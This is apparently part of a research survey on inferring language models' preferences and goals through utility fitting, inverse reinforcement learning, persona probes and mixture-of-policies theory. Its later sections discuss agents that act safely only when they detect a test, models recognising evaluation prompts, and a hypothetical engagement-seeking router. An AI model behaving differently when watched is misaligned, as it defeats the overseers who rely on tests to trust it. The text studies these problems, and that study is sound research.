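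Mazeika and colleagues then looked for signs that the models use these utilities as an agent would. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. One experiment, which resembled a small IRL problem, used 20 two-step processes, each with two starting states and two end states. It tested whether a reward on the end states could explain the utilities of all four states. The fit improved with scale, but it was much worse when the transition probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work reduced the chance of promotion. In open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

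The accuracy measure checks only which outcome a model usually prefers, so it can miss a mix of rankings. Suppose a model follows one ranking 60 percent of the time and the exact reverse 40 percent of the time. Its usual choice in every pair follows the first ranking, so a single utility function predicts all of its usual choices. The other measures would reveal the mix. The model would look indecisive, and if it chose between the rankings anew for each comparison, 24 percent of triples would form cycles, compared with 25 percent for random choices. The low rate of cycles is therefore good evidence against a near-even mix of opposed rankings under the prompt that Mazeika and colleagues used, but it doesn't show whether another prompt would produce a different ranking.

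The Thurstone model treats any remaining inconsistency as random, but some of it was clearly systematic. When a model had no strong preference, it often chose the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o tended towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B. Averaging the two orders turns this pattern into an even split, just as pooling policies A and B did in the Left/Right example. Here the even split is probably right. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the pattern as a way of expressing indifference when the model has to choose, and utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted held-out choices better.

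They also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended on how they asked the questions. They translated and reworded the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. The utilities remained highly correlated throughout. None of these changes gave the models a different task to perform while choosing.

One sentence at the start of the prompt could have a much larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to the answers for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. We would expect such differences from role-play, but they show that the fitted utilities describe a network together with its prompt.

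The most widely quoted results are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such ratios are sensitive to small changes in utility. If the two curves have the same slope, a ratio of ten means the utility gap between them equals the gain from saving ten times as many people, and halving that gap would reduce the ratio to about three.

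### The same choices in five tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether results like these hold when the task changes. They gave five models the same choices in five "deployment contexts": a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a neutral prompt with only the question. In the first four, they added a line before the question to set the task and a line after the options asking the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing. Two experiments produced over 1.2 million choices.

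The first experiment revisited an audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham, which had found that ChatGPT systematically favoured countries of the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare 15 countries on four subjective traits, such as having "better vibes", and two objective ones, life expectancy and democracy. For each model and trait, they tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of these tests (40 percent for subjective traits and 31 percent for objective ones).

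They ran two control experiments on Llama-3.3-70B to see whether changes in wording or sampling temperature had similar effects. (This temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words.)

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Wording of the context and task lines | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Sampling temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |

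At the threshold they used, chance would produce a significant difference in about 5 percent of comparisons. Temperature therefore had no detectable effect on this measure, and three out of 30 is too few to show that wording had one. A more sensitive test did find some effect of wording. The countries' ranks shifted significantly in 9 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for context.

In the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues tested the utilities themselves. They took 50 outcomes from the six domains most relevant to safety, compared every pair, and fitted a separate Thurstone model in each context. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

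| Model | Average shift between two contexts, in ranks | Shifts that were significant | Outcomes with at least one significant shift | Median variation in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | 12% | 44% | 1.69× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 17% | 60% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.0 | 29% | 70% | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.9 | 18% | 60% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 33% | 70% | 3.68× |
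| Average | 2.5 | 22% | 61% | 2.47× |

Claude's and the small Llama's rank shifts are almost equal in size, although Trhlik and colleagues describe Claude as the model most sensitive to context and the small Llama as the least. The small Llama's choices are probably noisier, so fewer of its shifts reach statistical significance. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more coherently within a context, and this coherence can make differences between contexts easier to detect.

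Noise alone can't explain the changes in order. In a Thurstone model, an outcome with higher mean utility is chosen over one with lower mean utility more than half the time, however noisy the choices are. A context that only made the language model less consistent would therefore weaken its preferences without reversing any.

### A high correlation with large local shifts

The formula for Spearman's rank correlation shows how an average of 0.96 can coexist with so many changes. For n outcomes that move by d ranks each,

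ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) ).

With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of about four ranks. Most of the correlation comes from pairs that are far apart, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease and a nuclear war, and these stay in the same order in any context. If the outcomes "one preventable death is averted this year" for seven world regions occupied seven neighbouring ranks, reversing their order would leave the overall correlation at 0.995, although the model would have the opposite regional bias.

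The correlations within domains are lower. For human life, the least correlated pair of contexts had an average correlation of 0.71 across models, and only 0.42 for Qwen. World events were the most stable domain, with significant shifts in 7 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for animals. Self-preservation is harder to judge because it contains only four outcomes, so swapping two adjacent outcomes in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8.

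One of Claude's shifts concerned a trade-off between human life and control over AI. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above preventing a death for six of the seven regions. It did the same for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues measured exchange rates between outcomes by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's mean utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The exchange rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

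These factors are harder to interpret than the rank shifts. The largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed, and the wording and temperature controls covered only the country experiment. The ratios also depend on the value of "no change". If two outcomes are 4 and 2 units better than no change, their ratio is 2. If no change becomes one unit less attractive and nothing else shifts, the outcomes are 5 and 3 units better and the ratio falls to 1.67. This may have happened with Mistral, which ranked the status quo much lower when writing a Reddit post. The ratios swing even more when an outcome is worth about the same as no change, which probably helps explain why a tenth of pairs varied by a factor of about 22 or more.

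### The neutral prompt is also a context

The results don't support treating the neutral prompt as a measure of what a model really prefers and the other contexts as distortions. Utility rankings under the neutral prompt differed more from the rest than those in any other context except the Reddit post. In the country experiment, all five models ranked the Global North higher under the neutral prompt than their average across contexts, and lower than that average in the vlog script. An audit that used only the neutral prompt would have made every model look more favourable to the North than it usually is, and so would have understated the bias of Mistral, Qwen and Claude towards the Global South on subjective traits.

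Under the neutral prompt, models wrote formal reasoning, more like a school essay than a vlog, with more hedging than in any other context. A bare question may lead the model to respond as if it were answering a survey or taking a test. The neutral prompt samples one component of the mixture rather than the pooled policy.

Part of the effect seems to arise while the model is reasoning. When Trhlik and colleagues made Qwen answer the utility questions without reasoning first, the median variation in exchange rates fell from 2.33 to 1.36, and significant rank shifts fell from 29 to 19 percent of cases. In the country experiment, however, Llama-3.3-70B showed more significant differences without reasoning (41 of 60 comparisons, compared with 22 with reasoning), partly because its answers were more consistent.

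Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only five models, only in English, and left out contexts such as legal and medical writing. They also didn't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants. They argue that the choices depend on context either way. That is enough for predicting choices, but inferring goals requires knowing which of the two changed. A speechwriter who argues for higher taxes for one client and lower taxes for another may have been trying to write what the client wants both times.

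### From one game to another

A model's stated preferences may also differ from those it acts on. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared the two using three games in which private and shared interests can conflict. In a public goods game, contributions raise the players' total earnings but cost the contributor. In a collective-risk game, both players risk a loss if they contribute too little. In a common-pool game, taking too much depletes a shared resource. A language model played each game for one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule it knew.

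Abels and colleagues describe the model's goal, up to a constant factor, as

U = θₘ [ (1 − θₐ) X + θₐ Y ] − θ_eq |X − Y| + θ_env E,

where X is the model's own money, Y is the partner's money and E is the effect on the environment. The weights θₘ, θ_eq and θ_env set the importance of money, equality and the environment, and θₐ is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. They estimate these weights together with five features of the decision process: how closely choices follow their estimated value, how much the future counts, how often the model plans only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat itself, and its rate of random choices. This is a restricted version of the reward-and-planner pair that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It can't represent an agent that acts against its own reward, so it avoids the ambiguity between a goal and its opposite by assumption.

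Three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) also completed 15 elicitation tasks, most of them established in research on human preferences. Judging by their responses, all three valued the partner's money about as much as their own and cared a good deal about the environment. In the games, the weight on the partner's money was close to zero and the environmental weight was much lower than in the tasks.

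A difference of this size can reverse the prediction. Suppose each token contributed costs the contributor a net 0.5 and gives the partner 0.8, and only money matters. An agent that values both players equally gains 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 per token and should contribute everything, while one that values only its own money should contribute nothing. Abels and colleagues used the preferences fitted to the elicitation tasks to predict the final round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the language model earned more for itself than predicted. Poor planning can't explain this, because no later rounds remained to plan for.

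Preferences fitted in one game were more useful for predicting another. For this test, Abels and colleagues gave the models 23 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They fitted preferences and decision features in one game and applied them to another without adjustment. In most cases, the transferred fit predicted choices at least as accurately as a benchmark that was given the persona's intended priorities and assumed optimal play. It also assigned much higher probability to the observed choices, but this is less impressive because the benchmark gave almost no probability to any action it calculated to be suboptimal.

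The transfer is evidence that something stable guides a model's choices across games, but the persona instructions were the same in both games and may account for much of that stability. The transfer also included the decision features, so some of its success may reflect how consistently a model chooses rather than what it values. Even with the same instructions, the estimated preferences sometimes differed considerably between games. For personas that cared only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. Each game had only one description, so the experiment doesn't test changes of context like those studied by Trhlik and colleagues.

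### Rewards recovered by IRL

A few studies apply IRL directly to text that language models produce. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from each model's outputs. They looked for a weighted sum of text features that scored the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic ones.

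The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models with the recovered rewards and got results similar to those from the original reward. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 percent to 6.2 percent with the recovered reward and to 6.7 percent with the original.

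The experiment shows that IRL can recover a useful reward when researchers know which property to look for. It is a weaker test of whether IRL can discover an unknown goal, because the training pairs already contrasted non-toxic with toxic text. The recovered reward function also wasn't unique, since eight of the 60 saved during fitting performed similarly well but differed in the sizes of their rewards for harmless text and penalties for toxic text.

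In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) make this ambiguity explicit by inferring a probability distribution over rewards. They process the data in rounds, starting each round from the previous round's distribution, and treat a shrinking spread as evidence that the ambiguity is falling. They suggest that a growing spread would indicate conflicting data or a badly specified reward.

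In their model, however, the spread shrinks even when the data conflict. Each round adds a term to the precision of each weight (one divided by its variance) at the best fit, and this term can't be negative because the log-likelihood is concave in the weights. This holds even if two rounds come from contexts with opposite preferences. With 10,000 choices split evenly between Left and Right, the method would estimate a reward difference of zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02, which implies near-certainty that the agent is indifferent. A large change in the average weights from one round to the next would be a better warning sign, if each round covers a single context.

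Both studies assign a reward to the output alone, so a given sentence has the same value after any prompt. This is a reasonable first approximation for toxicity, but neither method can represent a preference that changes with context. The restriction matters less if the aim is to train a better model, as in Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because the reward then doesn't have to describe an existing goal.

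### One value system, one flexible objective or several sets of preferences

If a language model has a single value system and everything else is noise, changing the task should have no systematic effect. This account works well for large differences in value, such as those between curing a disease and starting a war, but not for finer comparisons, where contexts reverse preferences and can move all five models in the same direction. A reasonable compromise is to treat the contexts as sharing a ranking but deviating from it, as the like-minded teachers discussed earlier do. But the deviations are largest for some of the trade-offs that safety researchers most want to measure, including those between human lives.

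A single objective that takes context as an input can explain all of the results, but only because it is so flexible. With "no change" fixed at zero, a utility function over 50 outcomes has 49 free means. One that also depends on which of five contexts applies has 245, and it can reproduce every ranking because it has a separate set of means for each context. Five separate sets of preferences would have the same 245 means, so the quality of the fit can't distinguish between the two accounts.

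A single objective could be distinguished from a list of separate preferences if it had to be simpler than the list. For example, a model might always choose what it expects the likely reader to approve of. A researcher could fit that objective in some contexts and use it to predict choices in a new one, such as a legal memo. Accurate predictions would favour a single objective, but if every new context needed its own measurements, separate preferences would be the better description. The transfer between games in the study by Abels and colleagues is a partial test of this kind.

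Choices that span contexts would also help, because choices made within each context can't show whether an outcome is worth more in a news article than in a Reddit post. The observer likewise could not tell whether policy A or B received more reward overall. Setting "no change" to zero in both contexts makes the numbers comparable only by convention. To compare the contexts, a researcher could let a model decide which task to work on next, or how to divide a fixed budget between two tasks.

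## Where does the comparison with a mixture of policies fail for a trained model?

In a mixture of policies, a hidden draw with fixed odds chooses which policy acts. If an observer can see everything a language model reads and writes, no hidden draw remains, and the model is a single policy whose choices depend on the text so far. Deployed systems often do have hidden variables, but the prompt influences them, so their odds aren't fixed. The theory's other assumptions also hold only partly. Some of these differences make a model's goals harder to infer, while others give investigators evidence about a model that nobody has about a person.

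| Assumption of the mixture theory | What happens in a language model |
|---|---|
| A hidden draw selects the policy | Nothing is hidden if the whole transcript is visible |
| The mixing weights are constant | The prompt changes them |
| Watching the agent doesn't affect it | Signs of a test can change its behaviour |
| There is a fixed number of separate policies | Behaviour can blend and vary continuously |
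| The policies have nothing in common | One network produces them all |

### The hidden draw

A language model writes one token at a time. Its trained parameters and the text so far determine the probability of every possible next token, so the probability that it answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model samples each token at random, and each draw affects later tokens only through the token it adds to the text. The model is therefore a history-dependent policy, and Kuhn's theorem implies that such a policy can reproduce the distribution of trajectories from any mixture of policies.

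A language model that reproduces the same mixture differs from the coin-tossing agent when an investigator forces the first move to be Left. The agent still goes Left next with probability 0.5, but the model must go Left with probability 0.68. This is because the model computes its next choice from the transcript, which is the same whether the model wrote the first Left or the investigator typed it in.

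Deployed systems often depend on text that the observer can't see. An operator may place private instructions before the conversation, a memory feature may add notes from earlier sessions, and many models write a long chain of reasoning that users never see. If r is the hidden reasoning, the observer sees answers with probability

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(y | x, r), summing over every possible r.

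This has the form of a mixture, with the reasoning in place of the coin. If the system settles on a plan while reasoning and keeps it for later turns, an investigator who edits only the visible text may again get 0.5, as with the coin-tossing agent.

Some services also use more than one model. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes routers that send each query to one of several models to balance quality against cost. If the router sends the harder queries to the larger model, a simple comparison of the logs can make that model look worse than it is.

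Fitted preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one model is cautious about everything and answers most of the medical questions, while a bolder model answers most of the others. The pooled record would look like the work of a single system that is especially cautious about medicine, although neither model treats medicine differently from other topics. An observer who knew which model gave each answer could separate the records. Otherwise, the observer has a mixture whose weights depend on the question. Even when developers log the assignments, Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context contain enough information to correct for the router's choices.

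### Mixing weights that depend on the prompt

The coin-tossing agent selects policy A with the same probability in every episode. In a language model, the weight on each kind of behaviour depends on the prompt, which the observer often writes. The fitted reward changes with these weights, so it depends partly on which prompts the evaluation uses.

Control over the prompt also gives the observer a new way to recover the policies. For two policies that choose Left with probabilities p and q, the earlier equation linking the frequencies of one Left (m₁) and two Lefts in a row (m₂) holds whatever the weights are:

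m₂ = (p + q) m₁ − pq.

A prompt that changed only the weights would move the pair (m₁, m₂) along a straight line.

| Weight on A | One Left (m₁) | Two Lefts (m₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Any two of these rows give a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.16, which yields the policies 0.8 and 0.2. When the weights were constant, the observer needed a third choice per episode to find the policies. Here two choices per episode are enough, and a third prompt can check the result. If its frequencies lie off the line, either the prompt has changed the policies themselves or there are more than two.

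The calculation assumes that the first answer doesn't influence the second. This is doubtful for a language model, because its first answer is part of the input for the second. An operator who controls the hidden instructions could avoid the problem by asking each question from the same saved starting point.

The selection can also change during an answer. In *Simulators*, an essay about OpenAI's GPT models, janus (2022) argued that each token the model produces becomes part of the prompt for the next, so the prompt does not pick one process from a list once and for all. A language model is therefore closer to the switching models fitted to mice and taxi drivers than to a single draw at the start. But in a hidden Markov model the next mode depends only on the current one, whereas a language model's next token can depend on anything earlier in the text.

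### Behaviour that depends on the test

So far, we have assumed that watching the agent doesn't change what it does. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops this assumption. Let h be the interaction history and z anything the agent can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as an unusual prompt format. The agent's policy is then π(a | h, z), the probability that it takes action a given h and z.

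The paper's main theorem assumes that the test covers only a finite set of histories, that the agent's policy may depend on z, and that two hypotheses about the agent give the same action probabilities on those histories but different ones elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no analysis of the test results can tell the two hypotheses apart, even with unlimited repetitions.

In the proof, the probability of a test record for each value of z is the product of the probabilities of the tester's questions and the agent's answers. The tester's protocol determines the question probabilities, and the answer probabilities are the same under both hypotheses. After averaging over z, each possible record therefore has the same probability under one hypothesis as under the other.

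The third assumption matters most. Two policies that agree throughout a test produce the same results whether or not the agent can recognise a test, but recognition makes wider testing less useful. If an agent ignores signs of testing, the tester can find out how it responds to a request by making that request. Otherwise, the agent may answer the same request differently in a test and in ordinary use. For example, an agent might follow policy A when it sees such signs and policy B when it doesn't. Every test record would then come from A, so checks for repetition, second environments and new menus would all point to a single policy.

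Santos-Grueiro compares three agents in a grid with lava and a bridge to the goal. Visible guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but half of the layouts in real use have none. All three agents behave safely in the test. The first avoids lava everywhere. The second needs the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The third also has the goal of saving steps, and takes a dangerous shortcut when few guardrails are visible. The test can't show whether an agent is robust, fragile, or pursuing an additional goal.

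Santos-Grueiro argues that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a policy with a special rule for tests, so a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude such policies, even if they seem too complicated to arise. The paper doesn't claim that good behaviour in a test is a sign of deception, or that tests are useless. Its conclusion about IRL is only that standard identifiability results assume the agent behaves the same way however the observer collects the data, and don't apply when the agent's behaviour changes with the method of collection.

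Making tests resemble ordinary use would help, and the paper calculates by how much. If tests and ordinary use are equally common, then

V ≤ √(2I),

where V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any action. I is the mutual information between the setting and everything the agent observes, which measures how much its observations reveal about whether it is in a test. Suppose the agent's only clue is a signal that is right 60 percent of the time. Then I is 0.020 (in natural units), and the probability of going Left can differ by at most 0.20. If the signal is right 90 percent of the time, the limit is 0.86.

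The bound is less reassuring for rare behaviour, because it limits only the difference in average behaviour, which a rare harmful action hardly changes. A cue that appears in one real episode in a thousand, and never in a test, carries only about 0.0003 units of information, yet the agent could act differently every time the cue appeared.

Current models can often recognise a test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of whoever had written various system prompts (the instructions that set up a conversation). For scenarios from an honesty benchmark, it often named AI safety researchers or machine-learning engineers, but it rarely did so for prompts from real applications. This shows that the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt when asked, but not that its behaviour depends on the difference.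 As Smith and colleagues point out, a model may not assess how realistic a scenario is unless asked.

### Blends and gradual changes

A mixture selects one policy or another, but a language model can also act on two sets of preferences at once. Suppose it averages the rewards of A and B. With equal shares, the rewards cancel and the model is indifferent, so an observer who infers indifference from an even split is right. With three parts A to one part B, the blend goes Left about as often as the mixture does. The difference is clearer in pairs of choices, as the blend starts with two Lefts in 44 percent of episodes and the mixture in 49 percent.

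Preferences may also vary continuously from one context to the next. Suppose the probability of Left can take any value between 0.2 and 0.8, with all values equally common. An observer who assumed two equally weighted policies would estimate their probabilities of Left as 0.67 and 0.33, and this fit would match the frequencies of one, two and three Lefts exactly. The first discrepancy appears in the frequency of four Lefts, which is 10.91 percent, while the fit predicts 10.84 percent. The observer would need about 750,000 episodes before this gap was twice the standard error. Until then, the data would seem to support two policies, although there are infinitely many.

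There is some evidence of gradual variation inside models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes work on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The default assistant sits at one end of this axis, close to helpful professional characters. Some conversations, including emotional ones, make the model drift away from that end, and it behaves less like a typical assistant.

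A single transcript can also contain several sets of goals. A model writing a story decides what characters do when they want opposite things, sometimes in the same scene. Even an ordinary answer may be inconsistent. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 telling a user that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then, in the next line, that it was correct. Their best guess is that the model was trying to portray an assistant who is knowledgeable but also says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

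### Preferences that share a representation

The identifiability theorems treat the hidden policies as unrelated, so learning about one gives no information about another. In a language model, the same network produces all of them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, 2026) tested whether the different personas (characters) a model adopts also share an internal representation of what they prefer.

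They first had two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which task to complete from each of many pairs. The pool of 6,000 tasks included mathematics, fiction and harmful requests. From these choices they fitted a utility for each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. They then trained a probe, here a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict the utilities. On tasks not used in training, the probe's predictions correlated with the default assistant's utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

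Next, they gave Gemma other personas, including an "evil" one that enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. They then applied the assistant's probe to Gemma's activations under the evil persona, and its predictions correlated with that persona's utilities at +0.24.

If the probe had given each task the same score as before, and its errors had been unrelated to the evil persona's preferences, the correlation would have been about 0.87 × −0.15 = −0.13. Fixed scores could have given a correlation as high as +0.37, but only if the probe's errors about the assistant happened to match the evil persona's preferences. The scores also changed with the persona. The probe scored harmless responses 4.52 higher than harmful ones under the assistant, but 1.15 lower under the evil persona. The scores did not reverse for a comparison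 probe that used only a separate model's encoding of the same text. A full reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the activations at the end of the model's response. In the other cases, the gap between harmful and harmless responses narrowed.

A correlation of 0.24 is still weak, and accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in the evil persona's utilities. Transfer was better for most other pairs. Among seven personas, including the assistant, every probe predicted every other persona's utilities better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest, with an average correlation of 0.44. But the probes remained strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. In tests that left out the assistant, their predictions correlated at 0.67 with that persona's utilities and at only 0.43 with those of the persona making the choices.

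Gilg and colleagues also changed Gemma's choices by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. As they moved the steering strength from its most negative to its most positive setting, the default assistant's probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99, and the average for the six other personas rose from about 0.05 to 0.95. Steering in a random direction had no effect. The method could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, so the direction doesn't simply make the model follow its persona instructions more closely. The experiments don't entirely rule out that the direction makes a task more prominent instead of more attractive.

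The results for Qwen were much weaker. The same kind of steering didn't work, and probes barely transferred between its default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Probes trained and tested on the same version reached 0.94 and 0.71. In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, the assistant's probe beat the comparison for all 11 fine-tuned characters. Whether personas share a representation may therefore depend on the size of the model or on how developers create the persona.

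If personas do share one, an observer can use data about some personas to learn about others. With 2,000 training tasks in total, training a probe on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation of its predictions for the remaining personas from 0.49 to 0.71. The theorems that treat components as unrelated do not use this connection.

### Where the goal might be

Two personas could use the same internal scale to rate opposite things highly, so a shared representation of value doesn't imply a shared goal. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, has goals in a system with several personas.

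The comparison may fail because a trained model mostly acts as a single persona. According to Marks and colleagues, training on large amounts of text teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose goals then explain most of what users see. The theory accounts for some otherwise puzzling results, such as why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people. Perhaps this happens because both are typical of a malicious character. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model does not become broadly malicious, presumably because complying no longer suggests malice.

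Another possibility is that an agent behind the personas has goals of its own. People online often picture it as a "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. In an extreme situation it might stop acting as the Assistant, so knowing the Assistant's goals would not be enough to predict the system's behaviour.

janus rejects the idea that anyone is behind the mask. On this account, a text predictor is more like a law of physics than an actor, and it would simulate a character with the opposite goals just as readily. No single reward function describes it well, because the text it learned to predict came from people with incompatible aims. janus grants that one can trivially describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function, but argues that in this case doing so explains little. The reward defined over whole histories has the same weakness. Part of the argument, however,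 concerns models trained only to predict text, which never learn from the consequences of what they write. Reinforcement learning does reward a model for the results of its own output, so this part doesn't carry over directly to current assistants.

An intermediate account, which Marks and colleagues call the router view, would be especially difficult for mixture methods to handle. Suppose developers train an assistant to keep users engaged, and the network learns to try different personas until one holds the user's attention. None of the personas needs to care about engagement, but the rule that selects them serves that goal. An observer could recover every persona and its reward and still miss the goal of engagement, because it would show only in how the mixing weights respond to the user.

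The evidence doesn't clearly favour one account. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it prefers and a harmful one it dislikes. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. The same pattern appeared across many variants, but the version trained only to predict text usually gave both results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text in which the Assistant wasn't speaking. But trained models usually continue text outside a dialogue much as plain predictors do. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file. Marks and colleagues think this counts against strong versions of the shoggoth view,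 but that the observations as a whole give little evidence either way.

Gilg and colleagues looked for an underlying agent by checking whether transferred predictions leaned towards a common set of preferences. After they controlled for the persona that supplied the training data and the one making the choices, the remaining predictions resembled the assistant's preferences no more than they resembled several other personas' preferences. They conclude that the predictions do not clearly lean towards any one set of preferences independently of the persona. They compared only the seven personas, so they could have missed an underlying agent with quite different preferences.

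The persona may not have consistent goals. *LLMs Roleplay Characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most developers other than Anthropic have made almost no effort to give their assistant a coherent character. Goals outside the persona could also become more important as reinforcement learning grows. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the persona selection model says reinforcement learning could come to use more computing power than training on text. Marks and colleagues agree that more reinforcement learning would give such goals more opportunity to develop, but say their theory didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training.

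### What investigators of models can do

An investigator can start a model from the same text repeatedly. Unlike a person, a model without stored memory doesn't remember earlier questions, so the investigator can change one detail of the text and attribute any systematic difference in the responses to that change.

Smith and colleagues consider this a major advantage for working out why a model does something. They compare it to studying a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors, or it may be trying to mislead its owner. To help tell which, one could check whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. With a model, an investigator can set up many such variations by editing the prompt. Gilg and colleagues, for example, changed one sentence about a person's interests in a ten-sentence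 biography. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the probe's score changed more for the task related to that interest than for any of the other 49 tasks.

If a model answers directly, an investigator with access to its output probabilities can read the probability of each choice and multiply the probabilities along a sequence, which removes much of the need for sampling. Hidden reasoning complicates this. Arghal and colleagues found that once a model has finished reasoning, the probability of its chosen action is close to 1, even when another run might lead to a different action. Because the uncertainty is in which chain of reasoning the model produces, they ran the model repeatedly and counted its actions.

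Arghal and colleagues also show how internal evidence can help separate a mistaken belief from a different goal. GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way across grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole grid in view. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it started reasoning. The probe identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions.

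They used these reconstructed maps to judge the model's moves. On average, 82.5 percent of moves were optimal on the map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58 percent were optimal on the map, which suggests that the model often pursued the right goal with a wrong picture of the grid. Some of this agreement could be coincidence. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a mistaken move will often be optimal on a slightly different map. The real grid also explained more of the moves than the map did, since 87 percent were optimal on it.

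After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the probe's map fell from 75 to 60 percent, while a separate probe's success at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. The model may have replaced information about the grid with a decision about what to do. But it was hard to show that the model used the information the probes found. Replacing its activations with those from an altered grid changed its moves only when Arghal and colleagues did so in all layers at once and at certain points in the text.

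The probes also don't explain the earlier puzzle about the useless key. In a further test, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. The reconstructed maps had no category for keys, so they can't show why.

### Limits on attributing goals

Smith and colleagues explain why such puzzles are harder to solve when the agent is a language model than when it is an animal. An observer who knows two of three things about an agent (its beliefs, its desires and its actions) can often work out the third. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the desires and the beliefs are uncertain.

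Prompts can change beliefs as well as goals. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In scenarios from the honesty benchmark, models almost always dropped their assigned identity when told to stop role-playing. A false statement about identity could therefore reflect a changed belief in one context and role-play in another, and only in role-play does the model say something it "knows" to be false.

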